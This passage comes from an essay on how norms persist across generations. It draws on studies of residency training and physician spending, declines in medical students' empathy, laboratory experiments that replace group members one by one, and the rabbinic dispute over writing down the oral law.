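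The gap was widest among recent graduates, at $2,434 per patient, or 29 percent, in the first seven years after residency. It persisted for up to 15 years but was not statistically significant at 16 to 19 years. This pattern counts a little against the objection about selection, because doctors who chose high-spending hospitals out of an existing inclination to spend would probably have kept it. But Chen's team compared older and younger doctors rather than following the same ones as they aged. The oldest had trained in the early 1990s, when residency may have had less effect on how doctors spent.

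A doctor may order a scan because she thinks thoroughness is a duty, because she fears a lawsuit, or because everyone at her old hospital ordered one. The bill doesn't show which reason she had, or whether she could have managed without the scan.

In *The Association Between Residency Training and Internists’ Ability to Practice Conservatively*, Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues (2014) used results from the examination that American internists take after residency. For some questions, the right answer is the most restrained option, such as watching and waiting. The researchers scored these questions separately and compared the scores with how intensively doctors practised in the region where each candidate had trained, measured mainly by how many physician visits similarly ill patients had.

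Programmes with stronger candidates might do better on any set of questions, so Sirovich and her colleagues used the rest of the examination to divide the programmes into four tiers of medical knowledge. Within every tier, graduates from less intensive regions did better on the questions about restraint. The Geisel School of Medicine's *Residency Training Predicts Physicians’ Ability to Practice Conservatively* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, these graduates were also at least as good at recognizing when a patient needed aggressive treatment, so they had not simply learned to do less.

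The tiers account for differences in knowledge but not in temperament, and cautious students may prefer cautious hospitals. An examination also measures what a doctor can recognize when only a mark is at stake. The same doctor may act differently with a frightened family in the room and a test that is easy to order.

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,714 internists who first took the examination in 2002, moved to another region after residency and took a later version about ten years after the first. Among doctors with the same initial score, those now working in the most intensive regions scored at about the 45th percentile on the restraint questions, compared with about the 52nd for those in the least intensive regions, after adjustment for personal and practice characteristics.

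The effect is small. By the researchers' own conversion, it is between a third and a half of one question out of about sixteen in a typical examination. Overall scores were also lower in the intensive regions, so some of the loss may be of general knowledge. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors choose where to work. Still, unlike Asch and Chen, they had a score for each doctor from before the new environment could have had much influence.

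Among the 1,146 internists who stayed where they trained, the intensity of the region made no difference to the change in restraint. If the movers' scores had fallen because doctors everywhere drift towards doing more, those who stayed in intensive regions would probably show some sign of it too. It seems more likely that doctors gradually take on the habits of the place they move to. This differs from the first section's arithmetic, where the decline is towards a natural level and nobody teaches a rival norm.

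Junior doctors may sometimes influence senior ones. A 2026 study, *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse among infants*, looked at babies in hospital with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Staff often leave oxygen sensors on these babies longer than necessary. Teams with frontline residents overused the sensors less than teams of attendings, even after adjustment for other factors. The reason is unknown. Residents may have learned newer advice, or attendings may be more careful when they have to explain their decisions.

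### Ethical erosion and the dispute over empathy

In 1994, Chris Feudtner, Dimitri Christakis and Nicholas Christakis published a survey of American medical students in their clinical years. They asked students whether they felt that training was wearing away their ethical principles, which the researchers called ethical erosion. Such a survey depends on students' memory of their earlier selves, but it can detect changes that test scores would miss.

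*Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* opens with a case from an Iranian hospital. An intern was writing up notes on an elderly, obese patient when a resident came in, looked at the patient with contempt and used a nickname about her weight. The intern was furious but said nothing, to stay on good terms with the resident. As a first-year student, the intern had objected aloud to a superior's unethical behaviour.

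The intern still believed that the remark was wrong, but had become less willing to act on that belief when doing so might lose a colleague's goodwill. An ethics exam would probably not have detected the change. A student watching the scene would have seen two doctors treat the nickname as unremarkable. The normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its standard, could begin this way.

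Researchers have tried to measure such changes mainly through empathy. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues developed the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire in which students rate their own attitudes. They reported that scores fell in the third year of medical school, when American students start working with patients. Jerry Colliver and colleagues re-examined the research in 2010 and argued that it greatly exaggerated the decline. They said that the changes in scores were small and that self-ratings may not reliably show how doctors treat patients.

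Later work tends to suggest some decline in empathy. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, a 2023 synthesis of interview studies, cites two quantitative reviews that found a decline likely. *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?* (2024), a study of all five years at a British school, found an apparent drop as students began clinical work. Results from Greece are mixed. *Reliability of Greek version of the Toronto empathy questionnaire in medical students* (2022) found a decline, while *The Greek Jefferson Scale of Empathy* (2024), which used a different questionnaire, found nearly level scores in the first, fourth and sixth years, with a slight rise in the fourth, when students were taking their main course in medical ethics.

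Colliver's objection about self-ratings still holds. In the British study, the Leicester researchers concede that their scale measures an orientation, not conduct, but argue that this matters less for measuring change. That would be right if students used the scale the same way throughout. But a first-year student who calls herself empathic has met few patients. By the fourth year, she may have failed to comfort someone, and may rate herself lower although she now behaves better. Ratings by patients would help separate a fall in empathy from a more honest answer.

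The causes are less certain than the decline. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students’ empathy*, a systematic review from 2020, lists burnout, stress, long hours, lack of sleep and poor role models as possible causes, but says that nobody has clearly shown any of them to be responsible. One explanation in the review is that senior doctors cultivate emotional distance to protect students from distress and to keep conduct on the ward professional. If so, the scores fall because students learn a norm of detachment from their teachers. Doctors may well need some detachment, for example when operating on a child.

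In one study that the 2023 synthesis cites, American students of osteopathic medicine lost less empathy than other medical students. Osteopathic medicine is a parallel route to becoming a physician that stresses treatment of the whole person. Its schools may have passed on a different attitude, but they may also attract different applicants, as the residency programmes may.

Some schools have responded by teaching empathy explicitly. *Learning Language, Un/Learning Empathy in Medical School* is a student's account of a lecture that reduced empathy to an acronym and taught ways of talking that patients respond to well. Her classmates joked for the rest of the week about memorizing letters to become more caring. Some thought that people without empathy could at least learn a few phrases. Most said the acronym would help in the practical examination, where they could earn points for "fake empathy".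 An examiner cannot easily tell which students mean the phrases they use.

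## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one by one

Studies of doctors can't fully separate the effects of training from those of selection, but psychologists can avoid this problem in a laboratory by forming small groups of strangers, choosing each group's starting norm, and replacing the members one at a time. Once all the original members have left, the psychologists measure how much of the norm remains.

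Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, credit Gerard and colleagues with proposing this method in 1956. In a typical experiment, four people do a task together for a few minutes, then a newcomer replaces one of them and the group repeats the task. Each replacement counts as one generation, although it changes only a quarter of the group. To introduce a norm, the experimenter either trains the first members or uses confederates, who pose as ordinary participants but follow a script.

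### A light that seems to move

The best-known experiment of this kind, published by Jacobs and Campbell in 1961, relies on the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a tiny, still point of light seems to wander when seen in a completely dark room. Sherif (1935) writes in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* that this happens whenever an object has no frame of reference around it. People can't check their estimates of how far the light moves. Sherif and Harvey (1952) describe in *A Study in Ego Functioning* how uneasy this makes them, and some even feel unsure of their own position in the room. This uncertainty gives people good reason to listen to what others say they see.

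MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, describe the six conditions that Jacobs and Campbell used. In two of them, participants judged how far the light moved, either alone or in groups of three, with no confederates present. Their estimates averaged about 4 inches, the natural level. The other four had groups of two to four people, which at first included one to three confederates who claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. The confederates left one by one, followed by the participants who had sat with them.

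Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest conditions might produce a norm that lasted "without apparent diminution", but the estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in all four. The number of confederates made little clear difference. They attributed the fall to a small bias added by each newcomer, who went along with the others but gave slightly lower estimates than they did. The next newcomer then learned from a group whose estimates were already a little lower.

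Mesoudi and Whiten report that significant traces of the exaggerated norm remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. By then, even in a group of four, no one had ever heard a confederate speak, so they could only have picked up the exaggeration from other participants.

According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded that every lasting belief, even a superstition, must have some value of its own. They argued that social influence alone can't preserve a belief against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Estimates of a point of light are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and later experimenters found that whether a norm lasts depends on what kind of norm the group starts with.

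### Norms close to the natural level and far from it

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell had planted an unbelievable norm. People who judge the light without prompting give answers that span about 7 inches, but Jacobs and Campbell's confederates had all said 15 or 16. MacNeil and Sherif had their own confederates vary their answers over a more natural range. In one condition the answers ran from 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12, and in another from 15 to 21, centred on 18. A third condition had no confederates. The participants were teenage boys who didn't know one another, and each gave 30 estimates aloud in every generation.

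Both norms took hold at first. While at least two confederates were present, more than 90 percent of the real participants' estimates in the 18-inch condition fell within the planted range. The two norms then fared very differently. The table shows the whole group's average estimate and the share of estimates within the planted range for each generation after the last confederate left.

| Generation | 12-inch norm: average | Within planted range | 18-inch norm: average | Within planted range |
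|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 in | 83% | 13.1 in | 28% |
| 3 | 10.5 in | 74% | 10.6 in | 18% |
| 4 | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| 5 | 9.9 in | 65% | 7.6 in | 2% |
| 6 | 8.2 in | 37% | 7.0 in | 1% |
| 7 | 8.1 in | 37% | 7.1 in | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

These figures make it possible to estimate r, the share of the distance from the natural level that each generation keeps. The groups without confederates averaged 4.75 inches over their eight generations, so that can serve as the natural level. The groups with the 12-inch norm went from 6.45 inches above it to 2.55 inches above it in seven replacements:

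r = (2.55 / 6.45)^(1/7) ≈ 0.88

For the 18-inch norm, the distance shrank from 11.15 to 1.75 inches, which gives an r of about 0.77. Once all four members have been replaced, a group therefore keeps roughly three-fifths of the distance in the first case and one-third in the second. The result depends somewhat on the baseline. If the natural level were 4 inches, r would be about 0.89 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

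A single r is only a rough summary. The norm in the 18-inch groups fell fastest at the beginning, while the norm in the 12-inch groups held steady for several generations and then fell. MacNeil and Sherif ran each condition only twice, so chance may explain some of this. Still, the 18-inch groups started much higher than the 12-inch groups and ended up lower, which couldn't happen if every norm lost the same share of its distance in each generation. The more extreme norm lost a larger share, as well as more inches.

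The figures also complicate Jacobs and Campbell's explanation. Between the first and second generations, the average estimate in the 18-inch groups fell by 2.8 inches. If the newcomers alone had caused this, their estimates would have had to average about 11 inches lower than those of the boys they replaced. But 23 percent of the second-generation newcomers' estimates fell within the planted range, not much less than the 28 percent for their groups as a whole. The boys who stayed must have lowered their own estimates too, so they couldn't serve as a fixed standard for the newcomers.

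MacNeil and Sherif thought their norms lasted better than the one Jacobs and Campbell had introduced because theirs covered a wider range of answers. They may be right, but they also seated people 16 feet from the light instead of 8, and the light seems to move more at that distance. They didn't test a narrow norm under their own conditions, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the range mattered.

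MacNeil and Sherif gave two examples from outside the laboratory. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers taught the custom to the first wartime conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few of the old soldiers still used it. MacNeil and Sherif attributed this to the large number of civilians entering the army, the better chance of becoming an officer, and the lack of anything similar in ordinary American speech. English spelling is also awkward, but it has survived for centuries despite attempts to reform it. One likely reason is that people can look up a spelling when they are unsure, while soldiers could only go by what other soldiers did.

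### An easy procedure and a hard one

In a 1971 experiment that MacNeil and Sherif summarize, Weick and Gilfillan started groups with a way of working instead of an estimate. Three men had to offer numbers between 0 and 10 that added up to a target, without talking. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the members one at a time for eleven generations.

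By the fourth generation, groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy. The experimenters told each newcomer his group's procedure, but this instruction wasn't enough to preserve the complicated ones.

Weick and Gilfillan's results suggest that how long a norm lasts depends on why it is arbitrary. The easy procedures were arbitrary because others would have worked equally well, whereas estimates of 15 inches were arbitrary because they contradicted what people saw. The first kind of norm may last indefinitely because nothing pushes the group away from it, while people's own perceptions keep pushing them away from the second. Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that a lasting belief must have value of its own therefore seems too strong. A belief may last if it is no worse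 than the alternatives its holders are likely to try.

Changes along a chain don't always reduce effort, and they depend partly on what participants already know and believe. In 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people read a text and write it down from memory for the next person to read. Mesoudi and Whiten recount that English participants removed the supernatural episodes from Native American folk tales, or replaced them with more familiar events. Later experimenters found that stories passed along such chains drifted towards gender stereotypes.

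Some groups develop norms that experimenters did not introduce. Chester Insko and colleagues taught groups to make paper models and let them trade. The groups developed seniority rules that put the longest-serving member in charge, and newcomers learned to accept them. In a later experiment, some groups could only trade, while others had a neighbour that could take their models by force. The threatened groups responded with strikes, slowdowns and sabotage, and earned less money. Insko's team recorded what members said about these tactics as newcomers replaced existing members. These are among the few replacement experiments in which people had to work out how to treat one another.

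### Traditions of instruction

In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004), participants could talk to each other, whereas those in the dark room could influence newcomers only by calling out their own estimates. Groups of four students at the University of California, Davis, solved anagrams printed on red or blue cards and had to agree on the colour each time. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to sit through a time-out of one, two or three minutes. Every twelve minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

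An anagram took about a minute on average, so red earned roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue earned about 12 cents a minute with one-minute time-outs but only about 6 with three-minute ones. The larger payment for blue was tempting, and most groups had at least one early generation that chose nothing else. But with three-minute time-outs, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute time-outs, groups generally came to prefer red but sometimes lapsed. With one-minute time-outs, where the advantage of blue was hard to notice, no strong tradition formed.

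All the groups began instructing newcomers almost at once and continued at a steady rate. Most of the instructions were accurate. Mistaken ones, which Baum and colleagues call myths, were about an eighth as common, and bare orders such as "Just choose red" were rarer still. In 13 of the 72 generations with three-minute time-outs, a group that preferred one colour chose the other once when somebody new arrived, to show them what happened.

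The myths usually supported the right choice. A newcomer who heard that time-outs lasted five minutes, when they lasted three, had a stronger reason to choose red. In the two conditions where red paid better, about 10 percent of the instructions to newcomers were myths, compared with 4 percent where blue did. Baum and colleagues suggest that members may have exaggerated to win newcomers over quickly. A person who learned the tradition this way behaved correctly and passed it on, but held a false belief about why it was correct. If the experimenters had shortened the time-outs, a group that relied on the myth might have been slow to notice, while one that still tried blue now and then would have had a better chance.

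A poor tradition can be hard to change. Two groups in the pilot runs settled on blue although two-minute time-outs made red the better choice. The experimenter eventually forced them to take some red cards, but most members didn't notice that no time-out followed, and both groups went straight back to blue. In the main experiment, most participants took little interest in how the payments compared. Usually one curious person worked it out and started the habit of explaining the payments correctly.

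The rules of the task gave the others an immediate reason to teach the newcomer, since nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed on a colour. Baum and colleagues expected less instruction if people could choose and solve their own anagrams. Marshall's journeymen butchers were closer to that situation, since they could keep cutting meat whether or not the apprentice at the wrapping machine learned anything.

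### When people can't tell what works

A learner who sees at once whether an idea works can risk trying a new one. If the result comes later, it's safer to do what the last person did. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Conservatism in Laboratory Microsocieties*, tested this with towers of raw spaghetti and modelling clay. They ran twenty chains of ten people. Each person watched others build for five minutes, then had five minutes to build as tall a tower as possible and earned a penny for every centimetre. In half the chains, the experimenter measured the tower immediately. In the other half, she measured it only after moving it to a table and leaving it in front of a fan for five minutes.

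Chains with delayed measurement developed more distinct styles than chains with immediate measurement. A rater who didn't know the purpose of the study compared photographs of all the towers and scored their similarity from 1 to 7. With delayed measurement, towers from the same chain had a typical similarity of 4.33, against 3.51 for towers from different chains. With immediate measurement, the figures were 3.72 and 3.67.

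This loyalty may have slowed improvement. Towers became steadily taller over the generations when people saw the result at once, but when measurement was delayed, the improvement in the height that counted was too small to be statistically reliable. Caldwell and Millen are cautious about this comparison because the difference between the two trends was not significant either. They also hadn't introduced any designs themselves, so people who expected a fan might have built similar towers simply because they liked the same sturdy shapes.

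Caldwell and Eve dealt with that problem by seeding each of twenty chains of five people with one of two designs, a cube or a tripod. Participants saw only photographs of the last two towers. Caldwell and Eve told some participants that their tower would undergo structural tests before anyone measured it. There were no tests, so the two conditions differed only in what people believed. Caldwell and Eve left out two chains run at a science centre, where the story about tests had seemed less convincing, but including them didn't change which results were significant.

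Among people who expected the tests, the towers of the third, fourth and fifth builders still resembled the planted design, although these builders had never seen the original. Among the others, the towers of those later builders showed no sign of it. Participants copied the cube as faithfully as the tripod, even though the cube was the worse design and people who stuck to it more closely built lower towers. Uncertainty about results thus helped preserve the poor design as well as the good one. The resemblance still faded along the chains, and Caldwell and Eve expected it to vanish within a few more generations.

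Delayed or unclear results are common in the professions. A doctor who orders an extra scan seldom learns what would have happened without it, which may help explain why Chen's doctors went on spending as their teachers had. The spaghetti experiments can't establish that, but they suggest that a norm, good or bad, lasts longer where its consequences are hard to see.

In 1977, Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with the moving light but told participants that they belonged to an organization. Mesoudi and Whiten report that these participants passed on the exaggerated estimates much more faithfully, and take this as a sign that people conform more readily within a group they belong to. Participants may instead have assumed that an organization had some reason for its standard, and so given less weight to what they saw.

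### Advice and example

Economists have studied a related question with games in which one set of players hands over to the next. In the game used in *Social learning and coordination conventions in intergenerational games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2003), two players each choose one of two options without communicating. They earn money only if they choose the same option, but one option pays the first player more and the other pays the second more. A convention about which to choose therefore helps both players, even though one would prefer the opposite convention.

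Some pairs could see what all earlier pairs had chosen and earned. Others received written advice from the previous generation about what to choose and why. As Mesoudi and Whiten describe the results, advice produced long periods in which both players followed the same convention, broken by short bursts of change, while the record without advice produced constant fluctuation. A player who sees only the record still has to guess how her partner will interpret it, whereas advice can tell her what to do next.

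Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, designed a game to rule out the possibility that people prefer advice simply because it contains more information. Eight players take turns, and each has a private number between −10 and 10. A player bets A if she thinks the eight numbers add up to more than zero, and B if she thinks they add up to less. Before seeing her own number, she learns either the previous player's bet or that player's advice, and then sets a cutoff. The computer bets A for her if her number is above it.

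The first player knows nothing about the other numbers, so her best cutoff is 0. If she bets A, her number must lie between 0 and 10, and will average 5. The second player should therefore set her cutoff at −5, because only a number below that would outweigh the first player's expected 5. If the first player bets B, the second player's best cutoff is +5. Later bets reflect several numbers, so players should rely on them more. The best cutoff is 6.25 above or below zero for the third player and about 8.2 for the eighth.

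Players set a cutoff that leaned towards the previous player's advice 74.1 percent of the time, but towards the previous player's bet only 44.2 percent of the time. In theory, advice and bets should be equally informative, because a rational player whose successor believes her advice should recommend the same bet she made. Players who did follow their predecessor relied on advice and bets about equally strongly. Players also earned more when they received advice, because those who saw only bets relied on them too little.

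People may have followed advice more readily because advisers had seen their own number before giving it, whereas players in the other version had set their cutoffs before seeing theirs. Çelen and colleagues therefore ran a version in which players saw their number before betting, and people were still less willing to copy a bet than to follow advice. Even then, only advisers earned an extra dollar if the next player bet correctly, and a newcomer may reasonably trust someone who gains from her success.

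In the version with advice alone, about one player in six recommended the opposite of her own bet. In such cases, a newcomer who hears only the advice learns something different from one who watches. Each player also had only one adviser, which is rare at work. Van Maanen's police recruits, for example, had to choose between their instructors and the veterans.

### Turnover in larger organizations

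Replacing one person in a group of four is a drastic change, and most organizations lose a much smaller share of their members at a time. Suppose that the veterans hold steady, that the person who leaves is typical of the group, and that each newcomer adopts a share s of the group's distance from the natural level. In a group of N people, one replacement then keeps this share of the distance:

r = 1 − (1 − s) / N

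If newcomers adopt 80 percent of the distance, r is 0.95 in a group of four and 0.998 in an organization of a hundred. The organization loses less with each replacement, but it needs a hundred replacements to renew itself completely, while the group needs four. After a complete turnover, the organization has kept about 82 percent of the distance and the group about 81 percent, so size hardly changes the loss per turnover. That loss takes ten years if the organization replaces ten people a year, and two years if it replaces fifty.

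These assumptions overstate a norm's durability in one respect, since the veterans in MacNeil and Sherif's groups didn't hold steady. They also understate it, because real organizations don't recruit or lose people at random. In 1991, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a simulation of organizational culture that combined hiring, socialization and turnover. An employer that selects recruits who already share the norm has less to teach them. If those who dislike the norm leave first, turnover may even strengthen it. Experimenters exclude both effects in the laboratory by deciding who joins and who leaves.

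### Short generations and low stakes

A generation in these experiments lasted for 30 estimates of a moving light, or for twelve minutes of anagrams. Caldwell and Millen's tower builders earned an average of 53 pence. Participants did not have to live with the group afterwards and, unlike Lave's apprentices, they had not joined it to become a certain kind of person.

Estimates spoken aloud also can't show what people believe. A boy who said 15 inches may have come to see the light move that far, or he may have wanted to avoid standing out. A change in what he saw would be a disposition he might carry into another group, while going along with the others would be outward behaviour that ended when he left the room. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to compare what people say in the group with what they report alone.

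MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that their task didn't involve the participants personally the way politics or religion does. They write that attitudes on such matters can last for generations, even after they have become harmful. On this view, the experiments underestimate how long a real norm would survive. But they might also overestimate it, because participants lost nothing by saying that a light moved 15 inches, whereas people often lose money or time by being honest or working carefully. A closer test of values would be to establish a norm of fair dealing in a group, let people profit by breaking it, and see how former members treated strangers.

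Most of the groups also had no fixed standard against which members could be corrected. Longer-lived communities can keep texts, appoint guardians of their tradition and punish members who depart from it. Researchers can't follow such arrangements over generations in experiments that last an afternoon. MacNeil and Sherif themselves wrote that a social psychologist who wants to study norms over generations must either turn to the work of historians or become a historian.

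## Rabbinic oral law and the dispute over writing it down

For several centuries, rabbis taught a large body of law by heart, and some of them forbade anyone to write it down. Later scholars wrote it down anyway and then condensed it into codes, while others warned about what Jews would lose. This history spans far more generations than any laboratory experiment on cultural transmission, and the people in it had more at stake than the participants in those experiments.

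The Written Torah is the Five Books of Moses or, more loosely, the whole Hebrew Bible. According to rabbinic belief, God also gave Moses the Oral Torah, further law and interpretation that teachers passed on by word of mouth. The Written Torah forbids work on the Sabbath, for example, but doesn't define work. The Mishnah, a collection of oral law that Rabbi Judah the Patriarch compiled in Palestine around 200 CE, lists thirty-nine kinds of forbidden work. Scholars in Palestine and Babylonia discussed the Mishnah for several hundred years, and the two Talmuds record their debates. "The Talmud" usually means the Babylonian one, which is larger and has more authority.

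Medieval rabbis believed that an unbroken chain of teachers had carried the Oral Torah unaltered from Moses to their own time. Jaffee (1999), in *Oral Tradition in the Writings of Rabbinic Oral Torah*, regards this as an ideological picture that helped rabbis answer Jewish opponents who called their tradition a fraud. But in a Talmudic story translated in Posen Library's *The Talmud on the Oral Torah*, God lets Moses visit the classroom of Rabbi Akiva, who lived many centuries after him. Moses sits at the end of the eighth row and can't follow the discussion. He is upset until a student asks for the source of a ruling and Akiva answers that it is a law given to Moses at Sinai. The rabbis who told this story evidently thought that a tradition could remain the same tradition even when its founder could no longer understand it.

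### Learning by heart

Another passage in the Talmud describes how Moses first taught the oral law. He taught Aaron, then gave the same lesson to Aaron's sons while Aaron listened, then to the elders, and finally to the whole people. After Moses left, Aaron repeated the lesson, then his sons, then the elders, so that everyone heard it four times. Whether or not anyone ever taught this way, the arrangement would help correct errors. When Aaron gave his version, his sons had already heard the lesson three times from Moses and the elders twice, so they could notice a mistake. In the moving-light experiments, by contrast, newcomers to the later groups had never heard the original.

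Scholars also drilled themselves. Elman (1999), in *Orality and the Redaction of the Babylonian Talmud*, cites a report that Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi, recited his mishnah forty times before going to his teacher, Rabbi Yohanan. The academies had professional reciters, whom Jaffee compares to walking libraries, and rabbis consulted them when unsure of a text's wording. But learning the words of the law orally did not guarantee the judgment to apply them. A saying in tractate Sotah accuses the reciters of destroying the world, and the explanation there is that some of them decided cases straight from the texts they had memorized.

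Memory also failed. Elman counts more than 750 places in the Babylonian Talmud where the editors give alternative names for the author of a saying, often names that sound alike, such as Rabbi Abin and Rabbi Abina. Uncertainty about what a rabbi had taught sometimes affected the law. The Mishnah allows a fire to burn into the Sabbath if it has already caught the greater part of a log. Some reported that Rav, a rabbi of the early third century, took this to mean the greater part of the log's thickness, and others reported that he meant its circumference. In the late fourth century, Rabbi Papa ruled that the fire must have reached the greater part of both. He could do this only because those who passed on Rav's teaching had kept both versions.

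### The ban on writing and the reasons for breaking it

The ban appears in two places in the Talmud, Gittin 60b and Temurah 14b. Rabbi Judah bar Nahmani, who repeated Resh Lakish's lectures aloud for the audience, noticed that one verse of Exodus seems to contain two instructions. God tells Moses to write "these words" and then makes the covenant "by the mouth of" these words. Judah concluded that nobody may recite Scripture from memory or put oral teachings in writing. The school of Rabbi Ishmael drew a similar rule from the word "these", which it took to mean that Moses was to write these words and no others. Rabbi Yohanan was harsher, comparing people who write down laws to people who burn the Torah, in a passage quoted in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Temurah 14b*.

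These arguments from a verse don't explain what harm writing would do, but later writers suggested several answers. In one rabbinic legend, Moses wants to write down the Mishnah, but God refuses because other nations will translate the Written Torah and claim to be the true Israel, so the Jews need something of their own. Jewish Review of Books' *Mysterious Mishnah* notes that Christians did eventually translate the Mishnah after it was written down. The fifteenth-century philosopher Joseph Albo argued that no book can cover the endless new cases that arise, so God gave Moses general principles orally and left scholars to work out the details. Although Maimonides had already written the most ambitious code of Jewish law, he praised the ban in his *Guide of the Perplexed* because written texts lead to conflicting interpretations, careless reading and sects.

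The rabbis also had a reason for making exceptions. In the discussion translated in Posen Library's *Writing Down the Oral Torah*, Rabbi Dimi proposes sending a legal ruling in a letter, and someone asks how he could. The answer is that new material may be different, and that Yohanan and Resh Lakish themselves used to read from a scroll of *aggadah*, the stories and other non-legal teachings of the sages. Yohanan did so even though he had compared people who write down laws to people who burn the Torah. The two rabbis justified their reading with a verse from Psalms about a time to act for God because people have made his Torah void. They said it was better to uproot one law than to let Israel forget the whole Torah.

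Elman notes that all the rabbis cited in support of the ban in Gittin were from Palestine. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian, says nobody has written down the oral teachings because it would be impossible, not because it would be wrong. Some of the resistance to writing may therefore have been practical. But the Babylonian academies still preferred their reciters even after books had become plentiful in Iraq by the eighth century. In the tenth century, the head of one academy boasted that it had received its Talmud from the mouths of great men and that most of its members knew nothing of a book.

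### Whether the Mishnah first existed in memory or on paper

Historians disagree about whether Rabbi Judah the Patriarch produced the Mishnah as a written book. Jacob Epstein concluded from internal evidence that the sages of the Talmud had a written Mishnah (Bin-Nun, *When Did the Oral Torah Become a Written Text?*). Saul Lieberman argued that Judah's circle published it orally, by teaching an authoritative version to reciters. Epstein's student Jacob Sussman went further in *Oral Law Taken Literally* (2004), arguing that rabbis composed and transmitted their literature entirely by mouth until at least the eighth century.

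Sussman's best evidence, reported in Rosen-Zvi's *Orality, Narrative, Rhetoric* (2008), is that no source shows rabbis looking up a text of oral law when they forgot something, or even when they disagreed about its exact wording. In other ancient cultures, a person unsure of a text would look it up. Elman's word counts in the Babylonian Talmud support Sussman's view. Forms of the verb "to write" occur almost 12,000 times, but more than 8,800 of these refer to what is written in Scripture, and most of the rest concern legal documents. The Talmud's editors also had no word for editing a text.

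Catherine Hezser finds this hard to believe, because no Greek or Roman group is known to have transmitted so large a work orally. Monika Amsler makes a similar objection about the Babylonian Talmud in a 2023 book. *The Babylonian Talmud and late antique book culture* (BMCR, 2024), a review of that book, recommends it but strongly disputes many of its claims. Rosen-Zvi replies to Hezser that the rabbis may have been unusual, since they had a religious reason to allow only one book, the Bible, into the classroom. Jaffee proposed a compromise in which speech and writing constantly influenced each other. Rosen-Zvi finds this plausible but unproven, because Jaffee has material move from speech to writing in one case and the opposite way in another, without showing why.

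Sussman's evidence is strong for what happened in the academies but weaker for what scholars kept at home. COJS's *The Redaction of the Mishnah* mentions evidence that individual sages had private notebooks. Elman thinks somebody must have written the Mishnah down before about 350, because its Hebrew doesn't show changes that came into the language around then. He also finds that written copies from this period didn't influence the Babylonian debates. A book can exist for a long time before people treat it as the authority and use it to correct themselves.

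Oral transmission didn't necessarily preserve the original words either. Jaffee describes Jacob Neusner's argument that the Mishnah's editors recast older sayings in standard patterns that were easy to memorize, which made the earlier wording impossible to recover. *The Fixing of the Oral Mishnah and the Displacement of Meaning* (Alexander, 1999) argues that the meaning still changed after the wording was fixed. One of Alexander's examples comes from the tractate on oaths. If a man swears not to eat, and then eats wheat bread, barley bread and spelt bread, he is liable once. If he swears not to eat wheat bread, barley bread and spelt bread, and then eats them, he is liable for each. The contrast teaches an unstated principle, that the more specifically he swears, the more he is liable for.

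Alexander argues that early reciters could vary the words as long as they kept such contrasts, because everyone knew the principle. Later scholars inherited exact words, compared phrases in new combinations, and found different principles, which they passed on as the official interpretation. David Weiss Halivni explains the same differences by saying that the original meanings were lost or corrupted in transmission. Alexander tests her explanation on only a few passages from one tractate, so it may not hold for the whole Mishnah. On either account, people recited the words correctly but misunderstood their original meaning, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who could repeat the order "+2" and still write 1004 after 1000.

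### Why the losing side stayed in the text

The Mishnah would be odd as a law book, because it often sets out several opinions and seldom chooses between them (Rosen-Zvi, 2026, *The Mystery of the Mishnah*). Some scholars have called it a code whose editors hinted at their decisions, and others have called it an anthology or a textbook. Its compilers kept many opinions that they knew most rabbis had rejected.

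The Mishnah gives two reasons for recording rejected minority opinions, both in tractate Eduyot. The first is that a later court that agrees with the minority can rely on its opinion, since judges may face different circumstances or find the old arguments weak. Rabbi Judah bar Ilai gives nearly the opposite reason. If somebody claims to have learned a different rule from his teacher, people can show him that his teacher was repeating a view that had already been rejected. This was a problem in an oral culture, where a student might honestly remember half of an old debate and take it for the law.

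Both reasons depend on keeping the name and status of each opinion as well as its content. The Talmud's editors also recorded the arguments, so a judge can see whether a majority rejected a view because of a verse, a practical worry or the facts of one case. Including the arguments makes the text long and difficult. The Babylonian Talmud fills 2,711 folio pages, and many of its debates end without a decision, so it doesn't much help someone who needs a quick ruling on whether a pot is fit for use.

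As the Talmud spread as a written book, medieval scholars began to notice contradictions that had rarely troubled people when it was oral, according to a Forward article on Talya Fishman's *Becoming the People of the Talmud*. The customs of their own communities often puzzled the Tosafists, the leading commentators of France and Germany. They could check those customs against the written Talmud, but they couldn't tell from it whether a custom that didn't match was an error or an older tradition that the editors had left out.

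### Maimonides leaves out the names

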